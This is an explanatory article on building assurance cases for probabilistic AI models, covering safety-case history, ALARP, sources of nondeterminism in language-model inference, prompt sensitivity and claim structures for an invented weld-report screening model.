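# Assurance cases for probabilistic AI models: provenance, explanation and documented limits in place of deterministic sign-off

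## What is an assurance case, and what does deterministic sign-off assume?

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use. Engineers write one when someone must decide whether to put a system into service and inspection alone is not enough, as with a flight-control computer, a nuclear plant or an offshore oil platform. An assurance case for safety is usually called a safety case, which is the older idea.

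Assurance cases for software have relied heavily on deterministic sign-off, which means approving a system after showing that it meets a fixed specification and always gives the same correct output for the same input. This works well for a program whose authors wrote down every rule, but it suits a language model poorly. Language models are probabilistic, meaning that their output for a given task can differ between runs or with small changes of context, so engineers can state their correctness only as a rate. Engineers can still build an assurance case for such a model, but they need other evidence.

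### Claim, argument and evidence

The claim is a statement that can be true or false, for example that a program finds every cracked weld that needs repair. The evidence is any record that bears on the claim, such as test results or a design review. The argument connects the two, usually by breaking the claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) ties the claim to "a defined application in a defined environment", so a case for a program in one workshop does not apply to the same program on an oil platform.

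Many assurance cases present the argument as a diagram. Goal structuring notation, which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, gives each kind of statement its own shape. The table below shows a small case in that notation for an invented program. An inspector types a crack length into a form, and the program returns "repair" or "accept".

| Label | Element and shape | Statement | Place in the argument |
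|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal (rectangle) | The program answers "repair" for every crack that needs repair | Top claim |
| C1 | Context (rounded box) | Lengths run from 0.0 to 50.0 mm in steps of 0.1 mm | Context for G1 |
| A1 | Assumption (oval marked A) | Inspectors measure and type each length correctly | Context for G1 |
| St1 | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argue that the rule is right, and that the program follows it | Links G1 to G2 and G3 |
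| G2 | Goal (rectangle) | Every crack that needs repair is longer than 3.0 mm | Supports G1 |
| G3 | Goal (rectangle) | The program answers "repair" for every permitted length above 3.0 mm | Supports G1 |
| Sn1 | Solution (circle) | A welding engineer's signed review of the limit | Evidence for G2 |
| Sn2 | Solution (circle) | Code review and boundary-test results | Evidence for G3 |

In the diagram, solid-headed arrows lead from each claim to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows attach the context and the assumption. The author draws arrows from G1 to G2 and G3 to assert that G1 is true if both G2 and G3 are true. No goal may support itself, even indirectly. A hollow diamond under a goal marks a line of argument that the author has not yet developed.

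The notation helps readers find the weak spot in an argument quickly, but as SCSC itself points out, drawing the diagram does not make the argument sound. A sceptical reader of this case would go to A1, which has no evidence beneath it. If an inspector types 2.9 for a 29 mm crack, the whole case fails even if the program works correctly. Assurance engineers call a stated doubt like this a defeater, meaning a reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient.

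Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that a finished case should establish both how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that assessment. For a critical aircraft function, the safety judgment might be that the probability of failure is below one in a billion per hour. Confidence in that judgment is a separate number. An excellent safety figure held with little confidence may be less useful to a decision-maker than a modest figure held with high confidence.

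### Piper Alpha and "as low as reasonably practicable"

On 6 July 1988 an explosion in the gas compression module of Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, set off fires that destroyed the platform and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, who chaired the public inquiry, found failures of communication and weak management control at the operator, Occidental. Government inspectors had visited the platform regularly and found deficiencies. The energy secretary told the British Parliament that Cullen thought the inspection system put too little emphasis on auditing how the company managed safety (Hansard, 1990).

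Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the principal one moved the burden of proof. Each operator would assess its own installations and present the result to the regulator as a safety case, under regulations that mostly set goals and left the choice of measures open. The government accepted this. The resulting 1992 regulations made it unlawful, once a transitional period ended in November 1995, to operate an installation without an accepted case, as HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) records. (HSE is the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator.)

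The idea was older. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, traces it through the licensing of nuclear plants under a 1965 Act and the safety reports required of hazardous chemical sites from 1984. Wilkinson also explains that once the regulator accepts a safety case, the operator's own description of how it will run the installation becomes binding. Departing from that description is then an offence, which matters for any system with documented limits.

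An operator must reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes the test from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The operator weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it, and may decline a measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. An operator may therefore have to adopt a measure whose costs exceed its benefits. It could decline to spend £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people.

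ALARP does not mean zero risk, and HSE accepts that harm will sometimes occur even where an owner has met the duty. The duty therefore does not require determinism, and a system that fails at a known, low rate can in principle satisfy it if the owner has taken all further reasonably practicable precautions. Where a technology is too new to have established good practice, the guidance calls for a direct comparison of the risk with the sacrifice needed to reduce it, which requires some estimate of how often the system fails.

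A written case can also mislead. Wilkinson reports that some poorly run installations submitted cases suggesting better conditions than inspectors found on site, while some well-run ones submitted poor cases. The best-known British failure involved an RAF Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that met an exposed hot pipe. In his earlier official review, Haddon-Cave criticised safety cases that start from the conclusion that the aircraft is acceptably safe and then collect support for it.

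### What deterministic sign-off assumes

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy wrote for Britain's nuclear regulator, examines the premises of conventional software assurance. Four of them carry most of the weight:

- The specification is complete, so that it fixes the right output for any permitted input.
- Engineers can trace each design decision to a requirement and inspect how the program carries it out.
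- Outputs are repeatable, so a test that passes today will pass tomorrow on the same program.
- Behaviour between tested values is predictable from behaviour at those values.

The crack-length program satisfies all four. It takes 501 lengths, from 0.0 to 50.0 mm, but a tester needs only six inputs to check it. The program should refuse −0.1 and 50.1 as out of range, answer "accept" at 0.0 and 3.0, and answer "repair" at 3.1 and 50.0. These are boundary tests, which use inputs on either side of each point where the answer should change.

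Six tests can replace 501 because the code contains only three comparisons. Every length from 0.0 to 3.0 follows the same path through the code, so if the answers at both ends are correct, the answers in between are too. A tester who could not read the code could not conclude this, since a stray line might accept a crack of exactly 17.4 mm. Boundary testing therefore depends on traceability. Three independent fields of this kind would allow more than 125 million combinations of inputs, but a couple of dozen tests plus a reading of the code would still cover them.

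This way of working has a strong record. Bloomfield and Rushby state that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify software against its specification, although the methods are mostly code review, static analysis (automated examination of the code without running it) and testing. They trace the failures to an earlier stage, the requirements. Their example is the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the flight-control function MCAS, whose designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. In the small case above, industry knows how to establish claims like G3, and problems usually start with G2 and A1. With a learned model, G3 can no longer be established in the same way, and G2 and A1 remain difficult.

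### A model that reads weld reports

Suppose now that inspectors write their findings in their own words instead of typing one number. In the invented example used from here on, a language model reads 10,000 weld-inspection reports a year, 500 of which describe a defect needing action. The model flags each report or marks it clear, and writes a short justification for each one it clears. An engineer reads every flagged report and the justification for every cleared one. The hazard is that the model will clear a report of a defect needing action.

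The target is that the model misses at most 1% of the 500 defect reports, shown at 95% confidence. At that limit it would miss five in an average year. The relevant failure rate is the share of defect reports that the model marks clear. Overall accuracy would be misleading, because a model that marked all 10,000 reports clear would be 95% accurate while missing every defect.

The 95% confidence in the weld target means that if the testing were repeated many times, the method used to compute the bound would give one that holds at least 95% of the time. Bloomfield and Rushby use "confidence" differently, to mean an expert's subjective probability of being right. Meeting the target would not by itself show that the risk is ALARP. If a cheap extra check would catch half of the remaining misses, a British operator under the ALARP duty would normally have to add it.

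The completeness assumption is the first to fail for this task. Nobody can write down the right answer for every possible report, and two competent engineers may disagree about "slight undercut, probably within limits". Adelard observes that if somebody could supply a rule that settled every input, a conventional program could probably do the job. Developers supply examples instead. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats these training data as the component's specification and concludes that it will always be incomplete.

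A model also lacks traceability, because no line of code makes porosity matter more in one joint than in another, so a reviewer has nothing to inspect. Repair is harder for the same reason. Changing the crack program's limit from 3.0 to 2.5 mm affects only the cracks between those lengths, but retraining a model to correct one kind of miss can alter its answers on any report. Adelard regards predicting the effect as infeasible for all but the simplest models.

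Repeatability is the assumption that people most often question with language models, since the same report can receive different answers on different runs, partly because of the way the software samples each word. Restoring repeatability would solve only part of the problem, because a weld model that always gave the same answer to the same report would still get some reports wrong every time, and no one would know which ones. Adelard notes that a trained model's failures are in principle systematic, like a program's. But no one can say in advance which inputs will trigger them, so in practice engineers do better to treat them as random.

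The most damaging loss is predictability between tests. A model might flag "3.1 mm crack at weld toe" and clear the same sentence when the inspector adds that the weld otherwise looks excellent. No boundary separates the two reports, so testers cannot choose a pair of tests that would settle the cases around them. According to the National Academies, safety here rests on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between training examples gets an answer between theirs, and some learning methods have difficulty providing this. One image classifier had learned to tell bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. Learning methods also tend to lose accuracy on rare cases as they gain it on common ones, which is a problem when the cases that matter are one report in twenty.

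That leaves mostly testing from the outside. Bloomfield and Rushby write that such black-box methods "deliver very low confidence", and Adelard doubts that, in many cases, any amount of testing could match the confidence expected of conventional software. Both judgments are persuasive for the systems these engineers usually assess, where the tolerable failure rate may be one in a billion hours. The weld target is much looser, at one miss in a hundred defect reports. A company can collect enough reports to test that claim, and it can arrange the work so that an engineer has some chance of catching what the model misses. Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar general recommendation, that where assurance of one component is weak, another should compensate for it.

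Several kinds of evidence then replace sign-off, in arguments that allow for a model that sometimes fails. An evaluation harness (the software, test items and scoring rules) runs the model repeatedly in a fixed configuration and counts its misses, and the count is used to calculate a statistical upper bound on the failure rate. A failure catalogue lists the model's known failures, their triggers and the controls against them. The tested envelope documents the range of reports and settings for which the measured rate holds, and a runtime monitor checks for reports outside it. For some outputs, a fixed check can replace trust in the model. Provenance records link each result to the exact model, data and prompt that produced it, so engineers can tell what needs retesting after a change. Explanations, such as the short justifications for cleared reports, count as evidence only to the extent that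 an engineer reading them can catch a wrong answer.

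## Why do a model's answers vary, and can the variation be removed?

A language model can answer the same question about a weld differently for four reasons:

- The serving software usually picks each word partly at random.
- Rounding errors in the arithmetic change with how busy the server is.
- Small changes in the wording of the report, or in the text around it, can change the answer.
- The provider may replace the model behind an unchanged name.

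Engineers who run their own servers can remove the random choice and the rounding differences, but the model will then run more slowly. Its answers will still change with the wording of the input. This probably matters most for an assurance case, because two inspectors rarely describe a defect in the same words.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next. The serving software turns the scores into probabilities and uses those probabilities to draw one token at random, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. To get the probabilities, the software divides each score by the temperature, raises e to the power of each result, and scales the resulting values so that they add up to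 1.

Suppose the model has read a report of a cracked weld and scores "flag" at 2.0 and "clear" at 1.0, with no other word in contention. For two candidates at temperature T, the formula reduces to:

P(flag) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(2.0 − 1.0)/T))

| Temperature | Probability of "flag" | Probability of "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

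At temperature 1, the model would clear this defective weld in about 27 runs out of 100. The formula doesn't work at temperature 0, so the software takes the highest-scoring token instead. Lowering the temperature makes the answers more consistent but adds no information about the weld. If the scores were swapped, the model would miss the defect in 73% of runs at temperature 1 and in every run at temperature 0.

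Sampling can also be made repeatable at higher temperatures by fixing the seed, the number that the random number generator starts from. The same seed produces the same draws, but the repeated answer could be one of the 27 in 100 that clear the cracked weld.

Customers of hosted models often cannot use these controls. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, its models from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards reject any temperature other than the default, and a temperature of 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier ones. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* gives the default for that model as 1.0. Microsoft offers a seed for OpenAI models on Azure, but its *Reproducible output* warns that answers still commonly vary when the seed and the reported server configuration match.

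### Why temperature 0 still varies

The same prompt often gives different answers even when the software always takes the highest-scoring token, which should make the answers identical. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab explains why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025.

The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of significant digits and round after every operation, so the order of addition can affect the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4 from left to right rounds 1004 down to 1000 twice and ends with 1000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1008, which rounds to 1010. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

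The order of addition depends on how many requests the server processes together. Servers group requests into batches to keep their graphics processors (GPUs) busy, and the small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide the work differently for different batch sizes. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kernel that adds four numbers, a, b, c and d, for each request. With one request in the batch, the kernel splits the sum between two processing units and computes (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, there is enough work to give each unit whole sums, so the kernel adds the numbers in sequence, as ((a + b) + c) + d.

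Batch size in turn depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, which a user can't see or control. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time, which is evidence against the common explanation that answers vary because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests will repeat its computation exactly, but the computation still varies from one user's point of view because that user's input doesn't include the other users' requests.

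The resulting differences in score are usually tiny and matter only where two tokens are nearly tied. But the model computes each new token from the text so far, so one changed token can change the rest of the answer. A model that reasons at length before giving its verdict has more places where this can happen.

### The Thinking Machines experiment

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a model with downloadable weights, 1,000 times at temperature 0. It received 80 distinct answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, in a sentence about Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

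The lab then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence for the explanation, at least for this model.

The lab's result is weaker evidence that the variation does harm. Queens is part of New York City, so the first split did not make any answer wrong, and the lab did not grade the rest. Other work suggests that the effect on accuracy can be large. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by Atıl and colleagues, who ran hosted models with settings that should have given repeatable answers. The gap between the best and worst possible task results across repeated runs reached 70%.

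Thinking Machines Lab measured the slowdown by requesting 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each from a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, running on one GPU. The standard version of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, took 26 seconds. An initial repeatable version took 55 seconds, and one with a better attention kernel took 42 seconds, 62% longer than the standard version.

### What serving software offers in 2026

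vLLM now includes batch invariance as a beta feature that an operator turns on with one setting. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists supported NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware and several dozen tested models, and gives an example of repeatable sampling at temperature 0.7 with a fixed seed. It warns of a performance cost without giving a figure. SGLang, another open-source serving program, has a similar mode.

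Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested how far these modes can be trusted. They varied four things that a server changes in normal operation: the other requests in the batch, how it splits long prompts, whether it processes tokens together or one at a time, and whether it reuses stored results from earlier requests. For each model and configuration, they made 784 comparisons to check whether the model's scores matched to the last bit.

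On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every comparison. SGLang's deterministic mode did too with one of the two attention kernels tested, but with the other it matched in only 3 of the 384 comparisons between processing tokens together and one at a time. On Gemma 3 4B, both programs produced mismatches in all four categories of comparison, whichever kernel they used. vLLM's list of tested models includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3, so an operator needs to check the exact model as well as the setting. The mismatches were in scores, and many would leave the text unchanged.

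Qin and colleagues also built their own engine, Vosti, which passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They proved, under stated assumptions and with a machine-checked proof, that its scheduling and storage do not affect the scores. Vosti currently runs on only one GPU.

Estimates of the overhead of deterministic inference vary widely, partly because they measure different things. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an average for SGLang's deterministic mode, while Zhao and colleagues tested large models under heavy load. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examines a server where only one request needs a repeatable answer. The lowest estimate comes from *EigenAI* (2026), which tests its own kernels on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs.

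| Source | What the researchers measured | Cost of repeatability |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Qwen3-8B on one GPU | 62% more time |
| LMSYS | SGLang's mode, on average | 34% slowdown |
| Zhao and colleagues | Batch-invariant kernels, worst case | 74% lower throughput |
| Gond and colleagues | One request in a batch of 11 needs repeatability | 56% lower throughput for the whole batch |
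| *EigenAI* | The developers' own kernels | About 1.8% more latency |

Gond and colleagues suggest that overhead like this may be why operators mostly keep such modes for debugging and verification. Methods with less overhead are appearing. CoRun, built by Zhao and colleagues, keeps the fast kernels and pads each batch to a fixed size during text generation, so the order of addition stays the same. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of batch-invariant kernels, although padding wastes a lot of computation when few requests are running.

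The weld company has only about 27 reports a day, so it could accept a model that ran at a quarter of its normal speed. On its own hardware, it could also process one report at a time and turn off the reuse of stored results, which should remove most of the variation without a special mode.

These guarantees apply only to a fixed configuration. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes in hardware, kernel version, number format and the number of GPUs that share the model. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents kernels that give identical results for different numbers of GPUs, but the other exclusions remain.

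Answers can also vary because the model itself changes, which no guarantee about kernels can prevent. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that on 24 June the company updated the model behind the name "chat-latest". A customer's program that used that name would have switched models without any change to its code. Customers can guard against this by pinning a fixed version, where the provider offers one, and logging which version gave each answer.

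### Does the same input give the same output?

Adelard, a consultancy, states that AI components "will consistently provide the same output when provided with the same input". It was discussing an AI system that works alongside a human operator and raises an alert when the two disagree. Operators make more mistakes on monotonous work, and Adelard argues that a consistent second opinion could catch some of those mistakes.

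This is wrong as a general statement about AI components. It is reasonable for a small image classifier that runs alone on fixed hardware, and it holds for a language model server if "input" means every request the server is handling, in the same order and with the same random seeds. It is false for an ordinary hosted language model, where "input" means one customer's prompt, as the 80 answers about Feynman show.

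An assurance case could still include a narrower claim about repeatability, with its own evidence. The weld company might claim that its model gives identical answers to identical reports on a named server, model and software version. It could support this by running the same set of reports under light and heavy load and comparing the answers. An unnoticed software update would then be a defeater for the claim.

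### What repeatability is good for

Repeatability makes failures easier to investigate. If the model cleared a report of a defective weld in March, an engineer can replay the report in June and get the same wrong answer. The engineer can then remove one sentence from the report or change one line of the prompt, and know that any difference in the answer came from the edit. Qin and colleagues point out that otherwise an operator may be unable to reproduce a request without recreating the load and stored results from when it first ran.

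An auditor can also rerun a sample of logged reports to check that the recorded answers came from the stated configuration. With only a log, the auditor has to trust that the record is genuine. When developers compare two versions of a model, server load no longer adds noise to the scores.

Removing the variation does not make the model more accurate. Qin and colleagues give the extreme example of an engine that is deterministic but useless because it returns the same meaningless token to every request.

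Repeatability even has a disadvantage, because a second run can't catch what the first missed. Suppose the weld model misses 1% of the 500 defect reports each year, and the company runs every report twice and flags it if either run does. A repeatable model would still miss five a year. If misses were independent between runs, both runs would miss only one defect report in 10,000, or about one every 20 years. Real models that vary will do worse than that, because they tend to miss the same difficult reports, but a second run may still catch some that the first missed.

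### Sensitivity to wording

A guarantee of repeatability covers only identical prompts. If an inspector writes "crack at the toe of the weld" instead of "crack at weld toe", the model receives different tokens and computes different scores, so the answer may change even with batch-invariant kernels.

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and separators, and kept the meaning the same. The accuracy of one model, Llama 2 13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. This was the extreme case, and the model is far weaker than current ones.

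Later work suggests that poor scoring inflated some of these results. In *Flaw or Artifact? Rethinking Prompt Sensitivity in Evaluating LLMs* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. They traced much of the apparent sensitivity to rigid scoring rules that rejected correct answers phrased in an unexpected way. The variation fell substantially when they had a language model judge the meaning of each answer. This objection applies less to the weld model, which answers only "flag" or "clear", so scoring is unlikely to reject a correct answer because of its phrasing.

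A prompt that a company has carefully tested on one version of a model may also work differently on the next. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 usually followed an instruction to answer directly without deliberating. In the company's tests of Fable 5.2, such an instruction stopped the model from reasoning first only at the lowest effort setting.

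The weld company would have to test rewordings of its own reports to measure the model's sensitivity to wording, because rerunning the same text will not reveal it. Suppose the model flags a defect report as written but clears two of ten equally good rewordings. At temperature 0 on a repeatable server, a thousand runs of the original would show no failures. But if inspectors were equally likely to use any of the ten rewordings, the model would miss that defect one time in five.

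## What can an assurance case claim about a model that sometimes fails?

An assurance case can claim that a model fails rarely enough for a stated use. Test results alone cannot support a claim that it never fails. Whoever writes the case has to keep the claim no stronger than the evidence and state the assumptions that connect test results to real use.

### Four claims from the same clean tests

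*What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* imagines a charity whose AI agent can read donor records and send emails. The charity runs 10,000 tests, and the agent never leaks confidential information. Someone could then make any of four claims:

- Observation: nobody saw a leak in those 10,000 tests.
- Evaluation: the agent passed the test suite.
- Generalisation: the agent will not leak information in use.
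- Impossibility: the agent cannot leak information.

The observation requires only accurate records and a scoring rule that can detect a leak. A rule that searches only for donors' names would miss a leaked address. The evaluation claim also requires the charity to fix the pass mark and the tests in advance. If the charity rewrites the prompt after every failure until the model passes, the result partly measures how well the prompt fits those particular tests.

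For a probabilistic model, the generalisation claim becomes a claim that failures will be rare. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) defines a classifier's failure rate as the probability that it misclassifies an input drawn at random from the operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use.

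Whether the weld company meets its 1% target can depend on the profile. Suppose the model misses 0.5% of defect reports in standard wording and 4% of those written in shorthand. If 5% of the defect reports in the test set are in shorthand, the average miss rate is 0.675%, which is within the target. But if inspectors write 20% of their defect reports in shorthand, the miss rate in use is 1.2%, which exceeds it. Dong and colleagues also distinguish tests that estimate reliability from tests designed to find as many failures as possible. Testing the model on a hundred deliberately awkward reports may be the best way to find weaknesses, but the share it misses is not an estimate of its failure rate in use.

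An assurance case can claim that a failure is impossible only if something outside the model prevents it. Removing the agent's access to the donor records would prevent it from disclosing them, but a prompt instruction to keep donor details confidential would not, because the model may not follow it. The weld company can't make it impossible for its model to clear a defect report, but it can guarantee that an engineer receives certain reports. If the report form has a box for cracks, a few lines of ordinary code can send every report with that box ticked to an engineer, whatever the model answers.

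### A target and a duty to go further

An assurance case can usefully split its top-level claim, "the system is safe enough", into two claims with separate evidence. The first is that the failure rate meets a numerical target, with a stated level of confidence. The second is that the developer has reduced the remaining risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

Each claim covers problems that the other misses. A program that misreads one stop sign in 200 might be as good as current methods allow, but a car that relied on it would regularly fail to yield to other drivers. A welding company that met its 1% target could still have neglected a cheap extra check.

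A developer can set the target by requiring that the system add very little to the risks people already face, that it be at least as safe as a comparable existing system, or that it do better on average than the people who now do the work. The last option is often the most practical for AI, because there may be no comparable machine. To set this target, the weld company could measure how many defect reports its engineers miss when they read everything themselves.

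Final testing supports the claim that the system meets its target, provided the team has not used the test reports during development. Choosing the model, revising the prompt and analysing errors on practice reports support the claim that risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). These activities rarely have a pass mark, so the team can continue until further attempts bring no worthwhile improvement, and record when that happened. Defining the task and monitoring the system in use support both claims.

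This division partly answers an objection in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The paper criticises safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) that rest on finding no problems in a finished system. It argues that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test planes didn't crash. But for a target as loose as 1%, a fair sample of reports can establish the rate however the model was built. The objection is much stronger against the ALARP claim, because tests of a finished model cannot show whether a safer design was available.

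### The stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for building the argument and the evidence together over six stages. The table shows how it applies to the weld model.

| Stage | What the developer must justify | Weld-report example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | How the model could contribute to a hazard | It clears a report of a defect needing action |
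| Safety requirements | Measurable requirements on the model that follow from the hazard | It misses at most 1% of defect reports, including reworded ones |
| Data | Data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Reports from every site, with enough of the rarer defects |
| Model learning | The choice of model and the way it was trained | The choice of model and prompt |
| Verification | That the model meets the requirements on unseen data | Harness results on reports held back from development |
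| Deployment | That it still meets them as part of the working system | A trial alongside the engineers |

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) derives requirements from hazards, using the example of a satellite that detects wildfires. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire. The system must therefore identify 95% of the active fires that its instrument captures, locate each within 200 metres, and alert the services within three hours of the fire starting. The other is a false alarm that sends crews to the wrong place, so the system must raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month.

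The weld case needs a similar pair of requirements, one limiting missed defects and the other limiting unnecessary flags. A model that flagged all 10,000 reports would never miss a defect, but it would save no work, and an engineer who had to review them all might start to skim.

AMLAS suits a developer who trains a model for one purpose. A company that buys access to a general-purpose language model knows little about the model's training data, so it cannot fully complete AMLAS's data and learning stages. It can justify its own test reports, prompt and choice of supplier, but the rest of the assurance case has to make up for what the company cannot inspect.

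### The system around the model

York's BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument places the model inside a larger assurance case with up to four linked parts. The top part concerns ethics, including who benefits from the system and who bears the risk. Below it, a system argument covers people, procedures and equipment. The system argument rests on an argument about a purpose-specific model, an argument about a general-purpose model, or both. AMLAS supplies the pattern for the purpose-specific argument, and evaluations, independent audits and deliberate attempts to provoke failures support the general-purpose argument.

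The weld company would need both model arguments, because it uses a general-purpose model for a specific task. Its ethics argument would have to address how the company saves money while the people working beneath a bad weld carry most of the risk. Habli and colleagues single out arrangements in which some groups bear risk and get no benefit, and the case has to show that the developer has eliminated such arrangements.

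The system argument has separate branches for safety inside and outside the defined operating context. The weld company relies mainly on the measured miss rate inside that context. Outside it, for example when a report arrives in another language, the measured rate no longer applies and the report should go straight to an engineer. Engineers can also mark any link in the diagram with a black square, called an assurance claim point, which leads to a separate argument about how far to trust that link. The list of hazards is an obvious place for one, because the case will have no claim, test or control for a hazard that nobody thought of.

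For a narrow use, the BIG argument is probably most valuable because it includes the people around the model in the assurance case. The risk from a 1% miss rate depends on whether an attentive engineer reads the justification for every report the model clears.

### The 2026 templates

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and built reusable templates from them. They sort claims into three families:

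- Assertion-based claims state that the system is acceptably safe, or at least as safe as some comparison.
- Constrained claims hold only under stated conditions. An "envelope-constrained" claim adds that the system will detect when it has left those conditions and move to a safe state.
- Capability-limited claims rest on what the system cannot do. The limit may come from outside, as when software has no network connection, or from the model itself, as when it reliably refuses.

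An envelope-constrained claim fits the weld model best, because the company has measured the miss rate only for certain kinds of report and can hand the others to an engineer. External and internal limits also need different evidence. An engineer can confirm an external limit, such as the lack of a network connection, by inspecting the configuration, but a claim that the model always refuses depends on tests of its behaviour and is therefore a claim about a rate.

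Lee and colleagues also classify arguments and evidence, using categories that deliberately overlap. Their "barrier" argument is that if one safeguard fails, another will prevent the harm. This depends on the safeguards not failing together. The weld company cannot assume that, because the engineer who rechecks a cleared report relies on a justification written by the same model that may have made the mistake. Lee and colleagues also list a comparative argument, "X is similar to Y, Y is safe, so X is safe", which is weak unless someone has shown that X shares whatever made Y safe.

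The review found that assurance cases often included a claim that a system was no worse than a baseline, but did not show whether anyone had assured the baseline. Many gave no information about how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence was, and at most 10% of the studies connected claims to monitoring after deployment. The templates therefore require an author to name any threshold or comparison, set quality criteria for the evidence, and list the events that would require a new assessment. That list of events is the starting point for cases that engineers update continuously.

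### A claim tree for the weld model

The top claim in the weld case is that the screening system is acceptably safe for the company's own inspection reports. Two claims support it. Claim T is that the model misses at most 1% of defect reports, shown at 95% confidence, and that this is good enough. Claim R is that the remaining risk is ALARP. The table breaks each into smaller claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption linking the two |
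|---|---|---|
| T1: A 1% miss rate is tolerable | Miss rate of engineers who read every report without the model | The model's misses are no more serious than the engineers' |
| T2: The harness counts misses correctly | Scoring rules, and labels from two engineers working separately | The labels they agree on are right |
| T3: The miss rate is at most 1%, at 95% confidence | Reliability statistics from the harness | The test reports are a fair sample of future ones |
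| T4: The model decides only on reports inside the tested envelope | Description of the envelope, and tests of the runtime monitor | The monitor recognises unfamiliar reports |
| T5: The configuration in use is the one tested | Provenance records | The provider never changes the model behind a fixed version name |
| R1: Every known kind of failure has a suitable control | Failure catalogue | Undiscovered failures are not much worse than known ones |
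| R2: Any report giving a crack length above 3.0 mm reaches an engineer in full | Code review and boundary tests of a fixed check | The check finds the length in the inspector's text |
| R3: An engineer reading the justifications catches some wrong clearances | A trial that includes wrongly cleared reports | Engineers read as carefully in daily work as in the trial |
| R4: No further reasonable measure remains | Record of the measures considered, with costs and reasons | The company searched widely enough |

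The target is meaningful only if all five T claims hold. The 95% confidence applies only to T3, where it accounts for random variation in which reports were chosen for testing. It does not account for the chance that the labels are wrong or that next year's reports will differ, so the company cannot say it is 95% confident in the top claim.

An error in T2 could do more damage than bad luck in T3. Suppose that among 500 reports of real defects, the labelling engineers wrongly mark ten as needing no action. If the model also clears those ten, the harness counts them as correct answers. A measured miss rate of 1% on the other 490 adds about five misses, for a total of 15. The true miss rate is then 3%, three times the target, and more tests with the same labelling errors would not reveal it.

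The R claims reduce the harm from misses that the target allows. If the model misses five defect reports a year and an engineer catches two of them from their justifications, three remain. The company should still keep this benefit separate from the model's own miss rate, because an engineer who has read 200 sound justifications in a row may give the next one less attention than a volunteer in a trial would.

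### Paper safety and motivated reasoning

Safety engineers call a case that only confirms a decision already made "paper safety". The standard example comes from the Nimrod Review, Haddon-Cave's official 2009 report on the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft. The Nimrod had flown for more than 30 years, and the people preparing its safety case largely assumed that it was safe and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. Haddon-Cave concluded that a properly prepared case would have identified the fire risk before the accident.

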